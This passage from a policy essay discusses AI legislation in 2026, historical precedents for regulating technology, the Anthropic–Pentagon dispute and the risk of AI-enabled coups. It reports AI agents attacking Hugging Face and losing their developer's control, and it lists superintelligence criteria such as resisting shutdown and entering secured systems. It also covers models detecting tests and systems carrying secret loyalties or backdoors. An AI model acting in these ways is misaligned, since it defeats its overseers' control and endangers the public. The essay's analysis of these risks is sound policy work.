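Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Developers say that current models already speed up research,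 so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how many criteria a model had to meet.

No comprehensive bill had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate or to override a veto. Trump resists anything that might slow the industry, but he has accepted that the White House accord could one day become law. He is therefore more likely to sign a bill limited to audits and incident reports than one that pauses development.

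None of the three speakers at the debate on state laws expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Nat Purser, who supports compulsory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public is paying attention and state laws put pressure on Congress. By her reasoning, state laws also give companies a motive to accept a federal law, but floor preemption weakens that motive because it leaves stricter state laws in place.

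### What the laws would have done about the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it gave California no power to stop the tests. It may not even have required a report. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That narrow definition may be one reason Bonta turned to older laws.

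The EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is more than any American state can do under these laws. But its rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as a critical incident, so it would have required a report within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the bill would give officials a lot of information but let them act only on large events. The attack injured nobody and is not known to have cost anywhere near $1 billion. The Secretary could have halted the model only after finding that it was about to do something far worse. OpenAI restricted its most capable models after the attack without any such finding. The emergency power would matter most if a developer refused to stop, and only if the Secretary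 was willing to use it.

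## Technologies that legislatures took under control

The FRONTIER Act would create a power to halt a model, and such powers have precedents. American officials can already keep a medicine off the market or an airliner on the ground. In Britain nobody may experiment on a human embryo without a licence. Legislatures set up these controls, and earlier ones over atomic energy, at very different stages of the technologies' development.

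### Atomic energy

Hardly any American voters knew about the atomic bomb before August 1945, when their government dropped two on Japan. The first bill to control the technology would have left the armed forces with much of the power over nuclear research. Many scientists at Oak Ridge, which had enriched uranium for the bomb, opposed it partly because they wanted to share their findings again, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. President Harry Truman abandoned the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon wrote a substitute that put civilians in charge. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts.

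Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* imposed stricter controls than any AI law now in force. It made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in the country. Private citizens could not produce the material for themselves, and companies needed a licence to make equipment for producing it. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Congress admitted in the act that it could not foresee how civilian uses of atomic energy would change society, and that any law would need revision.

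Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to open nuclear technology to private companies, because American officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Commission now had to build weapons, encourage commercial reactors and protect the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that a single agency could not reconcile these duties. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was nuclear power being "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

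In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. Before the commission had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners approved construction three to one and refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the experts' report. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

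The congressional committee that supervised the AEC was furious about the secrecy. In 1957 Congress made the agency publish its experts' reports and hold a public hearing on every reactor. But the committee was also pressing the AEC to get reactors built faster, and some of its members wanted the government to build six itself. Oversight by elected politicians made the safety debate more public, but it did not make safety the first priority.

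After the 1956 dispute, the committee's staff considered dividing the agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit good people. Over the next 15 years the AEC lost much of the public's trust. It withheld from Congress the disappointing results of tests on emergency cooling systems, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that its reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

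By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its promotion from its regulation, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission that year, giving its safety work to the NRC and most of the rest to a new energy research agency (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Three Mile Island meltdown came four years after the NRC opened. The split had removed a conflict of interest, but it had not led the regulator to look for the small equipment failures and operator errors behind the accident. The FRONTIER Act could recreate that conflict, because it would put its regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American industry.

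### The Austrian referendum

Austria finished its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and then asked voters whether to switch it on. The conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support in 1977, while the governing Social Democrats still wanted the plant. *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, by the House of Austrian History, reports that the Social Democrats' own youth organisation proposed a referendum. In *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, the anti-nuclear group PLAGE says the strongest argument for opening the plant was the money already spent on it.

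On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,839, a margin of less than 1 per cent of the votes cast. Some opponents may have cared less about the plant than about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had tied his political future to a yes. But he stayed in office, and six months later his party won an absolute majority in the general election. The referendum let Austrians reject one policy and keep the government that proposed it, which an election alone could not have done.

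Austria's parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks of the vote on the Zwentendorf plant, according to *The AAI-Page* (1998), in the campaign group newsletter Nuclear Monitor. The vote kept the plant shut, but Kreisky and his successors looked for ways to open it until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the House of Austrian History reports. Austria later wrote the ban into its constitution.

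The ballot also did not list an alternative source of electricity. Austria went on to build a coal-fired station a few kilometres away, and coal kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear energy does, so voters who were asked only about nuclear power may have chosen the greater danger. Voters do not always reject nuclear power, however. In 1976, voters in seven American states rejected measures to restrict nuclear plants.

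### Medicines

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Its maker had dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and had not tested the mixture for safety, which American law did not require it to do. The company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a word the rules reserved for drugs containing alcohol. A stronger law, stalled in Congress since 1933, passed in June 1938.

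Drug makers now had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product was safe before they sold it. But according to the FDA's history of the period, they could go ahead if the agency did not object within 60 days. A company therefore benefited when its reviewer was slow or overworked.

Frances Kelsey, an unelected medical officer at the FDA, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly telling the company seeking approval that its evidence was incomplete. In other countries, thousands of babies whose mothers had taken the drug were born with severe deformities. Even in the United States, the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials.

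Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but few of his colleagues were interested in his bill. Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962, and President John F. Kennedy signed a new law in October. It required makers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Since 1938, companies had been allowed to sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection. The new law gave the agency 180 days to decide and banned sales without its approval.

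The new requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, which was a problem of safety, and Kelsey had stopped the drug under the old law. Public anger gave Kefauver's allies the votes for a reform they already wanted. If the same happens with AI, the bills already before Congress will matter a great deal, even those with no chance of passing today.

People can also die while they wait for a useful drug to be approved. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new medicines had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more than they gained. New drugs also became rarer in Britain, so the law was not the only cause. In the same decade, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Drugs of that type do save lives, but practolol turned out to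 damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

Regulators have a reason to be too slow. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a scandal, while the families of people who died waiting for a good one seldom know whom to blame. Patients can push back if they organise, as AIDS activists did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the typical review fell from about two years to about one.

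Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that the faster drug reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. These estimates are good evidence that slow reviews cause deaths, but poor evidence against requiring approval, because the gain came from giving the regulator more staff while it kept its power to refuse drugs.

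### Human embryos

The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in July 1978. No disaster followed, but many people worried about what scientists might do with embryos in a laboratory. Four years later the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice. According to the Progress Educational Trust, the Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended a statutory body to license fertility clinics and embryo research, and a ban on research on any embryo more than 14 days after fertilisation.

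Fourteen days is roughly when the first trace of a spine appears and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the 16 committee members opposed all embryo research, and no argument was going to reconcile them with the scientists. But a limit in days also had a political advantage, because it was easy to check. People who disagreed about what an embryo is could still agree on whether a researcher had broken the rule.

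In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have ended embryo research, and it failed only because its opponents used up the time available. Alarmed scientists started a campaign. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional college set up a voluntary licensing body to show that researchers could behave responsibly. In December 1986 the government asked the public for its views on the rest of Warnock's recommendations, according to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates.

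MPs voted again in April 1990, without party instructions, and supported embryo research by 364 to 193. Days earlier, doctors in London had announced the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. The five-year delay had given scientists time to show the benefits of the research. Delay is less useful when a technology, unlike embryo research, might do serious damage in the meantime.

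The resulting law, which Parliament passed on 1 November 1990, covers embryos outside the body and donated eggs and sperm, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. Keeping an embryo past the limit can bring ten years in prison. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority issues the licences. Its chair cannot be a doctor or researcher in the field. Doctors and researchers must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats, so they can advise the Authority but cannot outvote its other members.

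It helped that the central rule barely restricted researchers at the time. In 1990 no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days, and scientists first came near the limit in 2016. Legislators find it much easier to forbid something that nobody can do or is selling yet.

The Act's definitions held up less well. In November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, because its drafters had assumed that every embryo came from fertilisation. Less than three weeks later, Parliament banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics credits the Act with more than 35 years of success, although no one can say which disasters, if any, it prevented. In 2026 the Council warned that science is again testing the Act's boundaries.

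### Aircraft

Congress began to regulate aircraft in 1926, partly because the industry asked it to. Manufacturers thought fear of crashes was keeping passengers away. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design meets its safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. The FAA can also ground a type of aircraft already in service.

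The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees itself, but a 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage them, and Boeing began doing so in 2009.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed the following March, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused new software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Most pilots had not known the software existed.

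Several inquiries looked at how the design had passed:

- The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to such a fault far more reliably than the real crews did.
- A panel with members from nine foreign aviation authorities found a month later that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge it independently.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 87 per cent.
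- The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Democratic staff wrote the House report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, so its authorship was partisan. In January 2020, a committee of experts appointed by President Trump's transportation secretary had concluded that the delegation system was sound. That view deserves some weight, because almost no passengers died in accidents on American airlines between early 2009 and early 2025, while manufacturers' employees did much of the checking. But those employees could be trusted with routine parts only if someone at the FAA knew which parts were not routine. Boeing made the software more powerful during development,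 and key FAA officials did not find out.

The FAA also hesitated after the first MAX crash. Its analysts estimated in December 2018 that the MAX might crash about 15 more times over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. China grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

Voters had little to do with how Congress responded to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Most of the people killed came from other countries and could not vote in American elections, though victims' families lobbied Congress hard. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. Those changes dealt with design, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because factory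 workers had not put back four bolts.

### When legislators acted

| Law | What came before it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | The bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | 12 months |
| American medicines law, 1938 | 105 deaths, autumn 1937 | About 9 months |
| American medicines law, 1962 | News of thalidomide, July 1962 | 3 months |
| American aviation law, 1958 | The Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 26 months |
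| Aircraft certification reform, 2020 | The first MAX crash, October 2018 | 26 months |
| British embryo law, 1990 | The first birth by in vitro fertilisation, July 1978 | 12 years |

Five of these six laws followed visible deaths, and each of the five passed within little more than two years, while the sixth took 12. Legislatures can evidently act quickly, but they seem to do so only after people have died. This is a serious problem for any technology whose first disaster could be very large. Scientists acted earlier with the recombinant DNA moratorium, but they had no power to bind companies.

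These governments also built up real expertise, which answers the claim that the state can never understand a difficult technology. Expertise was not enough, though, without the authority to act on it. Scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its critics' doubts about emergency cooling, and its outside panel had doubted the Lake Erie reactor, but the commissioners could overrule them. Kelsey, by contrast, could hold up thalidomide on her own. The federal centre that tests AI models is more like the AEC's panel, because it can report a danger but cannot stop a release.

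The Boeing 737 MAX is the best warning about AI bills that rely on private inspectors. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least not be the developers' own employees, but the office overseeing them would need engineers who could notice when a verifier missed something.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People have proposed most of these regulatory models for AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an international body for superintelligence like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued the next month that the nuclear model would not work. Inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them in secret. The analogy holds up better for training, because officials can count the huge numbers of specialised chips, housed in large buildings,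 that a frontier model needs.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for regulating algorithms like medicines in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They pointed out that the product is hard to define when several companies may alter a model before anyone uses it, and that nobody knows the full range of harms to test for. Unlike medicines, AI models can also change after approval, and some can detect that they are being tested.

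In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, holds up the Warnock committee as an example for governing AI. The committee's method would transfer well, since a mixed group of citizens and experts could spend two years studying AI as easily as embryos. But AI has no equivalent of the committee's 14-day limit on embryo research, and the nearest thing, a threshold of training computation, is already a poor guide to what a model can do. AI companies also have investors expecting trillions of dollars, which British embryologists did not.

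Amodei prefers the aviation model. In 2024, Yann LeCun mocked that kind of thinking by comparing worry about controlling superhuman AI to worry in 1925 about controlling airliners that would cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. The date weakens his comparison, because Congress passed its first aviation law in 1926, long before anyone had built a jet, and kept changing the rules as aircraft changed.

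The pace of AI development is a harder objection to this model. Boeing announced the 737 MAX, a revision of a 1960s design, in August 2011, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. In those five years, the FAA failed to understand one piece of the aircraft's software. AI models change far more in a single year, so an AI regulator would have only months to understand them.

The choice of cases also favours legislatures, because they did bring all four technologies under control. A list that began with leaded petrol, which American companies sold for about 50 years before federal limits began to take effect, would give a less encouraging picture of how often elected governments act.

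## When the government wants less restraint than the companies

In 2026 the Trump administration several times wanted AI companies to be less cautious, whereas regulators of medicines, embryos and aircraft are supposed to be more cautious than the industries they oversee. The administration pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military use and threatened developers that slowed down. These are hard cases for anyone who favours democratic control, because unelected executives were resisting an elected president.

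### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out these facts, which neither side disputes.

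In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

Amodei defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

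Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called his concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the government could not do without it. On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

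### The orders and the rulings

Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media the next day. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) heard the other.

| Order | What it did | Legal position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out | Lin ruled it unlawful |
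| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Risk label under the Pentagon's procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Risk label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the department | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

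Lin temporarily blocked the first three orders in March. The administration then removed its labels and let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a fair chance to respond.

Much of her evidence came from the Pentagon. In the four-page memo that was the government's main justification, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

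The D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The law it applied covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, whereas the law that Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even though the judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions".

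Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described quite different threats. The majority's definition is broad, since a company that programs its drones not to fly near airports also controls how its product works.

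The majority's stronger point is the practical one that an army cannot safely depend on a tool that might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. But that is a reason to buy a different tool, which Anthropic's lawyer told the court the government could do, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The two rulings interpret different statutes, so both interpretations can stand, but the rulings conflict over free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim. For now, a defence contractor may use Claude in its other business but not in its work for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that other federal agencies may still use Claude.

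Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

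### Who should decide what the armed forces may do

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and wanted "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" to decide, "not unelected tech executives".

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a calmer version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Joel Thayer, a lawyer there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

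Amodei agreed with much of this. In his statement of 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He described the two limits as a supplier's judgement about its product, and had told Michael in January that they came "from our understanding of how these particular models behave".

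Michael, however, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which RedState identifies from court papers as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February orders that Anthropic had no objection to that use. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, "veto" fairly describes what Anthropic wanted in those two areas, because a general would have had to ask the company for permission during a battle, which no general should have to do.

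In practice, though, Anthropic had little veto power. The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A sole supplier that refused would have far more influence over military policy, and the argument for overriding it would be much stronger.

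"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than Hegseth suggested, because the executive branch is usually the first to judge what the law allows, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls under the Patriot Act, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that one phone company, Qwest, refused to hand over records without a court order. The programme went ahead with records from other companies, so Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers.

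The democratic argument for controlling AI starts from the dangers that companies impose on other people, which give officials good grounds to stop a dangerous release. The argument is weaker for making a company supply something it thinks is dangerous, because refusing a sale usually leaves everyone else as safe as before. Governments do compel people and businesses in wartime, but they do so under statutes that a legislature has passed, such as conscription laws and the Defense Production Act.

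Private limits are still a poor substitute for law, because even a company that keeps them under pressure can abandon them when they become expensive. According to a Business Insider article summarised in Briefly's *The next big power struggle*, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it defied the Pentagon.

### The threat against slowing down

Austin reports that in September 2026, the month Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, Trump threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against frontier developers that tried to slow AI development.

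Part of this threat had a possible legal basis, because a joint slowdown might violate the Sherman Act, which allows criminal charges. But no federal statute requires a company to train or release models at a particular speed. OpenAI kept its training paused until 1 October and withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody has reported a prosecution for either. The threat could still deter the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed, since executives would risk prison as well as lawsuits.

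The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is harder to interpret. It concerns possible harm to consumers, so it could lead to more restraint, but an agency official told the *New York Post* that "we need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". Austin suspects that the administration will approve the cooperation it likes, such as the safety meetings in the White House Accord, and save antitrust enforcement for a slowdown in AI development.

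The timing only weakly supports that suspicion. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, and therefore well before Amodei's September essay. But the agency is not very independent of the president. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and he has since put its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with the companies Ferguson is investigating. Even a well-founded investigation could therefore look like a warning.

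### The president and Nvidia's board

Nvidia makes most of the chips that train frontier models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November the board announced it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reinstate him, which they had done by 23 November.

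The directors may have had their own reasons, because Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang left. But although no statute gives a president a say in who runs a private company, Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced chips to China, so its directors could not treat the president's request like anyone else's.

This dispute affected one kind of restraint, though it was not over a safety limit. Huang had lobbied for months to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved customers buy them. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

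In Congress, by contrast, the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner", and their party promised an investigation.

The episode also shows a weakness in corporate checks on a chief executive. In 2023, employees and investors forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back. At Nvidia, a president added to the pressure, which voters had not elected him to do.

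### AI and the seizure of power

Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons could also help a leader escape elections and courts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, explains how. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader whose AI systems could do the jobs of soldiers, police and officials would need far fewer people to cooperate.

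Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

- Institutions could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
- Someone who builds or alters a system could give it a secret loyalty that its users do not notice.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy.

The first danger applies most obviously to a head of state, but a chief executive could be responsible for the other two. Michael similarly warned in his memo that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He had no evidence of any, but a government is right to check for them in software it gives its army.

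The argument is a forecast, since no government yet has AI that could replace most of its soldiers and officials. But it weakens any proposal to deal with unaccountable companies by giving one president sole control. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, to have outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and to give several independent parties access to the most capable systems.

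Anthropic's two limits would do little to stop a leader who was ready to break the law, because that leader could ignore a contract or use another company's model. Before it reached that point, the limits could make officials justify a questionable use to someone outside the government.

### Oversight by several democracies

Amodei had warned in a January 2026 essay about "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and he wanted firm limits on how both democracies and dictatorships use AI. When CBS asked him in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." He then qualified this, saying he didn't know about "handing over" but favoured "some kind of joint governance".

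He gave no details, but a rule that several governments must approve a dangerous use would make it harder for any one leader to abuse the technology. The American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963 are a rough precedent. A British officer and an American officer each held a key, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

The two-key system only had to prevent a launch. Governments that jointly oversee AI would also have to approve training runs and releases, perhaps several times a year, and one government could block all of them for commercial reasons. Voters would struggle to know whom to blame for a bad decision. The country that hosts a developer could also ignore its partners, since its police and courts control the company's buildings and staff.

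Garrison Lovely doubts that Amodei would ever fully subordinate himself to any group of governments. In Obsolete, Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to governments having a say. He also points out that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis sat at the same table as the leaders of the G7, seven large democracies, when they met in June 2026. Amodei's distrust of a single government is reasonable, but it also suits his company, because Anthropic stays in charge until several governments agree on something better.

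### An order is not a law

Defenders of elected control can reply that none of these episodes counts against it, because a president's wishes are not law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress.

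The 2026 disputes fall at quite different points on Jackson's scale. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Congress authorised the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own work. But the law Hegseth relied on did not let him forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Congress has not voted on how fast companies should develop AI, and it gave Trump no role in choosing Nvidia's chief executive.

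An elected president can oppose both a company and most voters. Trump threatened companies for slowing down, while most Americans told pollsters they would accept slower development in return for safety standards. Hegseth spoke for "the American people" about Anthropic's limits, but neither the people nor Congress had voted on them.

Courts, legislators and voters have all restrained the administration to some extent. Judge Lin blocked its orders within a month. Trump's allies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it. In November, voters gave his opponents control of both chambers of Congress. The defence bill could soon limit chip exports that his Commerce Department has allowed.

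These checks are slow, and judges are cautious in wartime. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it heard the case. The court gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the military's choice of technology during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then, more than 100 corporate customers had asked Anthropic about the risk of doing business with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue. A smaller developer might have given in before any judge could rule.

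Congress could settle the argument over Anthropic's two limits. It could forbid the government to use any company's AI for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human control. It could instead require military suppliers to allow every lawful use. Either law would have more democratic legitimacy than a company's usage policy or a president's post.
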